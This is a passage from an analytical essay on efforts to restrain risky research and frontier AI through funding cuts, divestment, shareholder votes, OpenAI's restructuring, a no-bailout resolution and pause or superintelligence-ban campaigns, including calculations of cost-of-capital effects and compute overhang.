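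The US government continued to fund this kind of work until 2014. That summer, a group of scientists called for limits on experiments that could create pandemic viruses, and federal laboratories had a series of accidents. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, says in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that the government reconsidered because of the accidents. On October 17, 2014, the government stopped releasing money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

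The pause in funding for gain-of-function research did not require a vote in Congress, so critics of the research had to persuade only officials in the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Those officials could also end the pause, and they had said from the start that they would do so once the government had a new policy. On December 19, 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it after three years and two months. HHS had adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them, and the NIH director said in a statement (2017) that the research was important for developing countermeasures.

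The pause delayed some experiments in two projects by more than three years, but it did not end the projects or cost the laboratories their funding. According to HHS, both projects had passed scientific review in 2013. When the pause came, the researchers kept their grants and spent the money on other experiments. NIH sent the projects for review under the new framework in 2018, HHS approved them, and the researchers were able to resume.

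The next attempt was much broader. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a stricter review policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump discarded it the day before in an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with poor oversight, and to suspend it at home until a new policy, due within 120 days, was ready.

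In June 2025 NIH began terminating the foreign projects and suspending the others. By the end of July it had suspended dozens of grants, according to a letter from ASM (2025), the US microbiologists' society, on behalf of 40 organizations. Some suspensions had little to do with pandemic viruses. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, cites a *Washington Post* report that a senior NIH official, Matthew Memoli, added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. In a reply reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked for every project that might qualify and that staff had wrongly shortened the list.

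The U.S. government issued its new policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after it was due in early September 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could seriously harm society and has, or may well have, any of seven results. These include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and reviving an extinct one. Research that could *potentially* have such a result may still receive funding if an independent board concludes that it falls outside the ban.

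A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of future ones, and the board may audit a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work harmless. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss.

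Wain-Hobson, writing for the campaign group Biosafety Now in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, was pleased that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. ASM told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the board exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which the policy required by mid-November 2026. By then, a project that NIH suspended in June 2025 would have been on hold for 17 months without a decision on whether the ban applied to it.

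The ban has two large gaps. First, it stops only federal funding. Universities that receive federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind, but the policy does not forbid it, and the government admits that stopping it would take a new law. Trump had ordered a strategy on private research, along with any legislative proposal it needed, within 180 days. More than a year later, Jones Day (2026) noted in a November client summary that this was still something a working group would explore.

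Second, the policy permits purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Researchers may therefore still use federal money to design a new biological agent, such as a virus, on a computer, even if they can no longer make it in a federally funded laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than prohibit funding for it.

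### Virus hunting abroad

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid people to collect unknown viruses from wild animals, so that governments could prepare for the ones most likely to infect humans. Its first program, PREDICT, cost $208 million between 2009 and 2019 and identified about 1,200 new viruses. In October 2021 the agency announced a successor, DEEP VZN, with a budget of $125 million over five years. Washington State University would lead a group of universities and nonprofits working with local scientists in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

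The program planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Under pressure from Risch and others, Biden administration terminates WSU-led virus research*, or nearly half a million, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Critics thought that collecting so many unknown viruses could start the kind of pandemic the program was meant to prevent. They also noted that PREDICT had supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where COVID-19 first appeared.

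In November 2021 two Republican senators, Jim Risch and Lindsey Graham, wrote to Samantha Power, the head of USAID, to question the program. In February 2022 they asked her to stop it. As the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Risch could by custom place a hold on foreign aid that USAID had notified the committee about, even though his party lacked a majority.

The program also faced private pressure. The BMJ Group reported that two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, advised Power in December 2021 to shut it down. A third official raised concerns later. Power ordered a review, and the agency added stricter safeguards.

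In May 2023, Risch thanked Power for the safeguards but kept his hold, because he doubted that a development agency should be hunting viruses at all (Risch 2023). In July, USAID told Senate staff that it was ending the program. The public learned of this only in September, when the BMJ reported it.

It is unclear whether the hold or the private advice mattered more. Risch credited his own efforts. USAID said only that it had considered the "relative risks and impact" of its work. Each probably strengthened the other, since Power could expect continued opposition from Congress if she overruled the White House's own experts.

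DEEP VZN ended after 21 months, before anyone had collected a sample. The Spokesman-Review reports that the group had spent $7.6 million, about 6 percent of the budget. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that the agency had allocated about 10 percent. Either way, the critics acted while there was little to dismantle and few jobs depended on the program.

The researchers at Washington State University warned that other countries would do the work with less care, and said the Chinese government was still looking for new viruses. That may be true, but the Chinese work was already going on and would have continued even if DEEP VZN had survived. It counts as displacement only if it grew because the American program closed, which the researchers did not claim.

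PREDICT's history is a warning that a program can return after it ends. It ended in 2019 and returned two years later under a new name, with a planned budget of $25 million a year, compared with an average of about $21 million before. Another return through USAID became unlikely in 2025, when the Trump administration dismantled the agency for unrelated reasons. In an account that senators placed in the Congressional Record, Atul Gawande, the agency's former head of global health, lists its disease surveillance among the things that are "gone".

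### Conditions for success

| Program | Who could stop the money | What stopped | What continued or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI research | Science Research Council | Most support outside a few universities, for about ten years | Work abroad; British funding again from 1983 |
| TIA | Congress | The program and its office, from 2003 | Four DARPA projects; some tools under a secret budget |
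| Gain-of-function research | White House, HHS and NIH | Selected experiments, 2014 to 2017; a wider suspension from 2025 and a ban in 2026 | Paused projects cleared after 2018; private and computational work still legal |
| DEEP VZN | USAID, with a Senate hold | The whole program, from 2023 | Nothing clearly traceable to it |

TIA and DEEP VZN have the most in common. Each depended on one funder and had a name and a budget that critics could point to, and few people would lose much if it ended. The possible harm was also easy to explain, because people could picture the government reading their medical records or a scientist catching an unknown virus from a bat. Under Mancur Olson's theory of lobbying, campaigners have the advantage in roughly these circumstances, because the program's defenders are too few, or have too little at stake, to resist much.

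Gain-of-function research had an identifiable harm and one dominant funder, but no budget line of its own. The experiments were scattered among ordinary grants for studying disease, so officials had to decide grant by grant what counted as gain-of-function. Their decisions in 2025 included tuberculosis research and drew objections from 40 organizations. A campaign against "dangerous AI research" at a science agency would probably have the same trouble deciding what counts.

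British AI research was easy to cut because it had a main funder and few beneficiaries, and just as easy to restore because no one had identified a harm. A justification based on danger lasts longer, but it can also weaken once officials believe they have the danger under control, as it did when the virologists returned in 2018.

The campaigners also needed someone with power over the funding who already agreed with them. Wyden had a Senate vote to trade, Risch had his hold, and Matheny and Gastfriend worked in the same administration as Power. Public anger over TIA mattered because Wyden could use it. Without him, it might have led only to a hearing and a new privacy policy.

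### The programs that survived

Four successes cannot show how often such campaigns succeed. People write histories of programs that lost their funding, while small failed campaigns leave few records. The conditions the successes shared may also predict success less well than they seem to, because failed campaigns may have shared them too. Suppose 40 campaigns tried to defund a public program and four won. If all four winners and 32 of the 36 losers faced a single funder, then campaigns facing a single funder won 4 times out of 36, or 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for all campaigns.

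The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles, survived a boycott by scientists. Reagan announced it in 1983, when the nuclear freeze movement was near its height. Within three years, about 6,500 academic scientists and graduate students had pledged to refuse its money, many of them in the leading physics departments. Congress regularly gave the program less than Reagan wanted, but still provided more than $2 billion a year from 1986. The Clinton administration reduced the program's aims and renamed it in 1993, and its successor, the Missile Defense Agency, still exists.

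The Strategic Defense Initiative had one funder and one of the most visible budget lines in Washington, so those conditions are clearly not enough to get a program defunded. It differed from Total Information Awareness (TIA) mainly in the number of people who benefited. Billions of dollars went to defense contractors and laboratories in many states, and Reagan cared about it far more than Bush seems to have cared about TIA. The Pentagon could also hire others to replace the scientists who boycotted the program. It similarly turned to other contractors for Project Maven, its program for analyzing drone video, after Google gave up its contract in 2018.

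AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded, offers a wider set of examples of restraint. Besides the nuclear, cloning and vaccine cases, Grace lists fracking, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population), genetically modified food, and new recreational drugs. Genetically altering humans is one of her better examples. It might give countries a competitive advantage, but hardly any pursue it, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. China imprisoned a scientist after babies were born from embryos whose genes he had edited.

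The list does not correct the selection problem, because Grace looked for cases of restraint and did not count the failed attempts. It is also mostly about law and stigma. Few of the technologies slowed down because a government ended research funding, and several, such as fracking and recreational drugs, never depended on it.

Her example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, comes closest to public defunding. In the 1970s scientists agreed to a moratorium, and NIH followed it with safety guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Nearly 50 years later, NIH (2026) is proposing to replace those guidelines. They lasted so long partly because they let the research continue. Biologists had to accept safety rules and give up certain experiments, but they were able to build an industry. The example shows that funders can impose conditions on a valuable technology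 for decades, but not that they can stop it.

Public defunding therefore works best on a small, new program that has a name and few supporters. Frontier AI is a poor match, partly because its developers get most of their money from investors and customers. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than any science agency. Some of their customers are governments. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but each contract would cover at most about half a percent of a one-gigawatt data center, which Epoch AI estimates costs $38 billion. Grants matter much more to universities, where they pay for basic research, student training, and some AI safety work. A campaign against public AI grants would therefore mostly hurt people who are not building frontier models. It would also go against the direction of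 US policy. 27 UNIHTED, a group that supports NIH's researchers, worries in its *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026) that Genesis, a federal program for using AI in science, will take money away from other research.

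## Private investment and attempts to restrain it

### Where the money comes from

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta supply much of the money for frontier AI. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital expenditure for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. All four can spend this much because their older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software, are very profitable. Microsoft made a net profit of $133.7 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

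OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to fund them, so outside investors paid for most of their early growth. Some were venture capital firms, which buy shares in young private companies, and others were the developers' own suppliers. Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to Anthropic, together own 28.4 percent of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Critics call such investments circular financing because the supplier gets part of its money back as payment for computing power.

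Customers now pay for much of AI development. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) gives Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year as $693 million. The company's net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly from an accounting charge that used no cash.

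These figures come from a filing that Anthropic had to make to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has made no such filing, and reports of its revenue rely on unnamed sources. One source told Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Axios had put it near $70 billion. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

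The rest is debt. Chipmakers and cloud companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their spending plans, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some data center loans come from private lenders who do not publish their terms.

Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold 956.4 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion, and its founders sold about $2 billion of their own. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic therefore raised about $105 billion before fees, enough to build nearly three one-gigawatt data centers at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion each. Its commitments to buy or lease computing equipment and other items are far larger, totaling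 $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

The listing also tested whether fear could keep investors away. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI might behave unpredictably and advance faster than anyone could oversee it. Investors were also worried about an AI bubble. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers had thought Anthropic worth up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. Even so, the company sold about 19 percent more shares than planned, at a price above its target range. Campaigners would probably struggle to deter investors who bought despite a market slump and the company's own warnings.

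### Divestment and the cost of capital

Divestment means selling shares in a company one objects to. It is supposed to work by lowering the share price, which has to fall a little to attract another buyer. The sale itself takes no money from the company, because that buyer replaces the seller. At the lower price, however, the company must give up more ownership for each dollar it raises by selling new shares, and investors earn a higher return on what they pay. That return is the company's cost of capital. When it rises, some projects are no longer worth building.

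The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derived a formula for the size of the effect:

ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

ΔR is the gap in the cost of capital between the targeted companies and all the others when some investors refuse to hold the targets. ΔR* is the same gap when nobody refuses, so the left side is the extra cost that divestment imposes. On the right:

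- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets.
- V_D is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's value.
- γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that refuses to hold them. The remaining investors have to absorb the unwanted shares, so what counts is the ratio of the first group's money to the second's.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of the targeted shares and the others. If the two always moved together, ρ would be 1 and divestment would have no effect, because the remaining investors could swap one kind for the other without taking on any new risk.

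Berk and van Binsbergen applied the formula to American companies that a large ethical stock index excludes. They used a premium of 6 percent, a market share of 27 percent, a correlation of 0.93, and a 2 percent share of wealth whose owners refuse to invest in these companies. The result is 0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.8649), or about 0.000045, which they report as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

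The table gives their result, two variants they tried, and a fourth case calculated with the same formula. The last column applies each result to a $38 billion data center.

| Wealth that refuses | Targets' share of the market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital | Extra return needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points | $1.7 million |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points | $3 million |
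| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points | $40 million |
| 80% | 27% | 0.93 | about 88 basis points | $333 million |

No one would cancel a $38 billion project over $1.7 million a year. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that more than 80 percent of the market would have to take part in divestment for it to have a significant effect. They also examined how share prices changed when companies entered or left the ethical index. Entering raised a company's share price by about a quarter of one percent, too little to distinguish from zero.

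Other research suggests the effect is larger. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, in *The Price of Sin* (2009), found that US tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares, which many institutions avoid, returned about 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. If this avoidance caused the whole difference, divestment can raise the cost of capital by several hundred times the 0.44 basis points in the table. But some of the extra return may have compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits.

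Another reply is that divestment can hurt a company without lowering its share price. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury argued in a 2013 Oxford report on fossil fuels that divestment does most of its damage through stigma, which can put off recruits and customers and encourage legislators to act. This seems a better case for divesting from AI companies, since a university's announcement could attract attention even if other investors bought its shares immediately, though the effects of stigma are much harder to measure than changes in share price.

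Making financing more expensive could even do harm. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing became more costly. An AI developer that ran short of money might likewise cut safety testing before it cut training.

The formula describes trade in existing shares. When a developer sells new shares, as Anthropic did, investors who refuse to buy them withhold money from the company itself. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this matters much when a project looks profitable, because other investors will invest instead.

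A company that pays for its projects out of profits is even harder to restrain, because it does not need to raise money. Alphabet's operations produced $164.7 billion of cash in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. It spent $91.4 billion of this on capital projects and still had enough to pay $10 billion in dividends and buy back $45.7 billion of its own shares. If a divestment campaign had lowered the share price, Alphabet could have bought back more shares for the same money. A company that believes its future depends on AI is unlikely to build fewer data centers as a result, even though the lower price would in theory make buybacks a slightly better use of its cash.

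Alphabet may not be able to stay so independent. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that the company had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, more than the cash its operations produced in 2025. If that cash grows by 31 percent, as it did in 2025, it will reach about $216 billion and leave little for dividends or buybacks. Any further increase in spending would probably require borrowing, which would give lenders more influence than shareholders have had.

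### Shareholder votes

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors who object to a company's conduct keep their shares and use their votes. In the United States, shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. The vote is usually advisory, but directors who ignore a majority risk losing their seats.

Investors have filed dozens of shareholder proposals about AI since 2022. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) lists subjects that include privacy, misinformation, child safety, weapons and data centers' water use. Investors mostly ask for a report or closer board oversight. They did not ask Alphabet to slow down in any of their 2026 AI proposals, so even a successful proposal would have given people trying to slow dangerous AI projects only a little more information.

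In June 2025 Alphabet defeated three shareholder proposals for reports on the risks of its AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). One, on the company's use of data to train AI, received 12.3 percent of the vote. Another, on the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising, received 14.3 percent, according to PRI, a network of investors backed by the United Nations.

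Average support for AI shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Shareholder proposals of every kind averaged 24 percent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). The most popular AI proposal at the three companies in 2026 received 18.4 percent and was about whether Amazon's data centers would prevent it from meeting its climate targets.

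The founders of Alphabet and Meta could have defeated every proposal by themselves. Alphabet insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 6.9 percent of the company's shares but 58.9 percent of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7 percent of the votes. If Class B holders oppose a proposal and every other vote cast at the 2026 meeting supports it, it gets only about 32 percent of the vote.

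Two analyses estimate how outside shareholders voted in 2026. They assume that the founders' side cast every special vote against each proposal, and subtract those votes.

| Proposal | Official result | Estimate without the special votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make a board committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
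| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: end the two classes of shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The Meta estimates come from *Meta AGM Results*, which removes only Mark Zuckerberg's votes. Outside shareholders at both companies overwhelmingly want equal voting, but none of these AI proposals would have passed even with it. A 2024 proposal at Meta on AI misinformation would have passed under equal voting. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reported that it won 56.3 percent of the independent vote. Open MIC campaigns on the issue, but it counts votes in much the same way.

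Large investors can change their minds about a company's conduct without changing the result of a shareholder vote. Fortune (2026) reported that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund supported a 2026 proposal on how Alphabet oversees customers' data, including the risk of governments using it for surveillance. The proposal received 6 percent of the vote. Alphabet created a board committee on risk in October 2025, which met once that year, and then cited the committee as a reason to vote against the proposal on AI oversight.

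Microsoft's founders have no special voting rights, and support there has been higher. In December 2025, more than 26 percent of shareholders backed a proposal about customers, such as armies, misusing the company's AI and cloud services, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The proposal is on the ballot again for December 8, 2026, and the board opposes it.

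Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. In the 2026 season the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon sought to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it sought to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. In September the SEC's chair proposed ending the agency's oversight of the process and leaving it to the states. Microsoft has agreed to keep its current rules for a year, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

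Anthropic's new shareholders have even less power than Alphabet's. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the investors who bought shares privately have none. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anyone who wants Anthropic to slow down would do better to persuade the founders or the trustees than to buy stock.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Because OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, its critics could appeal to state attorneys general, an option they lacked with other developers. Attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, both had jurisdiction over it.

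The charity had created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and kept control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and the charity would give up control in return for shares. Investors were pressing for a change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could cut the round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The attorneys general could therefore influence up to $20 billion of funding that they did not control.

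Meta, a competitor, asked Bonta in December 2024 to block the plan. In April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups asked him to investigate and to protect the charity's assets. Later that month more than 30 people sent both attorneys general an open letter titled *Not For Private Gain*. The signers included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. *Not For Private Gain* argued that the charity's control over AGI was itself a charitable asset that no amount of shares could replace, and asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the charity in charge.

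On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Negotiations continued until October 28, when the two states let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors had to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation could require precautions, including halting the release of a model. OpenAI also had to warn the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

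The letter writers won much of what they asked for from a company with strong financial reasons to refuse. A committee with the legal power to stop a release is also more than any shareholder proposal has achieved. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the corporation, so the committee might have to overrule close colleagues.

The campaign did very little to slow OpenAI's work. About ten months passed between the original plan and the approved one, and during that time OpenAI continued to train models and released GPT-5. The conditions did not limit its spending or what it could build. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the corporation, which could now sell ordinary shares without the old limits on investors' profits. A year later OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The attorneys general probably made OpenAI easier to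 finance by settling the legal dispute.

### The no-bailout resolution

Lenders may charge AI companies lower interest if they expect the government to rescue those companies in a crisis. On October 29, 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, joined by 11 other Democrats, introduced a resolution against such a rescue. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* quotes a draft, under which Congress must refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or banks facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market. Help would go instead to the people harmed. According to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), the sponsors also want to rule out emergency loans and large payoffs for executives, and Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar resolution in the Senate.

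The sponsors are concerned about the cost to taxpayers, not the danger of the technology, so they could attract allies that a safety campaign would not. In October a writer in Townhall, a conservative outlet, urged Republicans to support the resolution, arguing that companies should bear their own losses.

A believable promise not to rescue AI companies could raise their borrowing costs much more than divestment does. Suppose a lender thinks an AI company has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and expects to lose 60 percent of the loan if it does. The expected loss is 3 percent of the loan a year, so the lender adds 3 percentage points to the interest rate. If the lender also thinks there is an even chance that the government would repay the loan in full after a failure, it adds only 1.5 points. Ruling out a rescue would therefore raise the rate by 1.5 points, more than 300 times Berk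 and van Binsbergen's main estimate for divestment. For a data center built entirely with $38 billion of borrowed money, that would add $570 million a year in interest. The numbers are invented, but the effect would be large under most plausible ones.

It is difficult to convince lenders that there would be no bailout. The resolution is not binding, and Congress could change even a law against bailouts. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down a rescue of the banks. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

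The resolution will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their chances will be better in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate.

The government can also help the industry before any company is close to failing. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call this a covert bailout. Their examples include the SEC's decision to exempt some data center debt from its usual requirements and a bill, passed by the Senate in November, to make it easier to build data centers and power lines. The resolution would probably not cover these measures, because its sponsors wrote about companies facing insolvency. OpenAI has also offered the government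 a 5 percent stake, according to Townhall. If the government accepted, it would have a financial reason to prevent a collapse.

A bankruptcy would not necessarily stop the work either. The court would let creditors sell the company's chips, buildings and trained models, and a competitor might get them cheaply. After the telecommunications bust of 2001, a similar sale kept Global Crossing's worldwide fiber-optic network running. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on the network before it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of the business for $250 million.

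## The campaign to pause AI development and ban superintelligence

If an AI developer goes bankrupt, another company can buy its chips and continue the same research as long as the research is legal. A law against the research would apply to every later owner. Campaigners have sought such a law since 2023, first by collecting signatures, then by briefing lawmakers in private, and then through a bill in Congress.

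### Two petitions

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a US nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office counts more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists among the signers, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

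No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he said this to correct an early draft of the letter, not to concede to it. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Both were weaker than GPT-4, so neither company had clearly gone against the letter's request. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

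Musk's behavior is easy to explain as a collective action problem, and others have since said openly that they would stop if everyone did. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he was willing to support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition. These offers require little of either company until someone arranges a mutual halt.

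The Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement on October 22, 2025. Its signers called for banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon.

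The 2025 petition attracted a wider range of people than the 2023 one, partly because it required less in the short run. The 2023 signers wanted to stop work on models more capable than the best one at the time. A company could agree with the 2025 petition and change nothing for years, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

### The overhang objection

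Some opponents of a pause think it would make AI more dangerous. While developers were forbidden to train larger models, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and algorithms all at once, making one large jump in capability instead of several small ones. People in the field call this unused capacity an overhang. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023).

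The size of the jump depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose the chips available to a leading developer would normally multiply by four each year, close to the past growth of training compute. The table shows how much more computation the first training run after a pause could use than the last one before it. The final column also accounts for algorithms needing a third as much compute each year as the year before.

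| Length of pause | Chips multiply by 4 a year | Chips multiply by only 2 a year | Chips by 4, algorithms by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 12 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 144 times |

The usual reply is that the world would have reached the same point at least as soon without a pause, because two years of ordinary growth also multiply the chips by 16. The model that follows a pause is no more powerful than the one people would otherwise have had by that date, but the pause removes the intermediate models. The disagreement is therefore about how people learn. If they learn mostly from accidents with slightly weaker models, a pause deprives them of those warnings. If they can learn a good deal by studying the models they already have, it gives them two years to do so.

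The middle column is probably more realistic for a long pause. Companies order chips largely because they expect to sell better models, and investors would be less willing to pay for data centers if the law forbade those models. Companies would not cancel many orders over a six-month pause, but the jump after such a short pause would be only about twofold. A regulator could also lift a long pause in stages, for example by letting developers double their training compute every six months. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had leapt ahead after a pause and found no clear example. AI may be unusual because developers can start using a warehouse of idle chips within weeks, but the objection applies mainly to a long pause that ends all at once.

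### ControlAI's briefings

The open letters depended on developers or governments reading them and deciding to act. ControlAI, a nonprofit that began work in October 2023 and operates in Britain, the United States and Canada, instead approaches lawmakers individually. It wants an international ban on superintelligence. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on the risk of extinction, because it believes vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws.

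ControlAI's staff treat persuasion much as a company treats sales. They divide a distant goal into steps they can count and try to get more people from each step to the next. First they meet a lawmaker and explain why some experts fear extinction. Then they ask the lawmaker to publicly support a written statement. After that they count the speeches, articles and interviews in which the lawmaker mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. A speech about deepfakes or lost jobs doesn't count. ControlAI thinks this method lets new graduates do work that otherwise depends on a few gifted people.

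By 2026 the group had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. In Britain it had about 110 supporters, roughly half of those it had briefed, and had prompted two debates in the House of Lords. One employee in Canada, who had never worked in policy, briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and the Canadian Parliament held several hearings. In the United States, the group had about one staff member and met with 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months.

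These are impressive numbers for fewer than 15 people, but the British supporters agreed to much less than a ban. They said that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and called for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A minister could meet that demand with safety tests and reporting duties.

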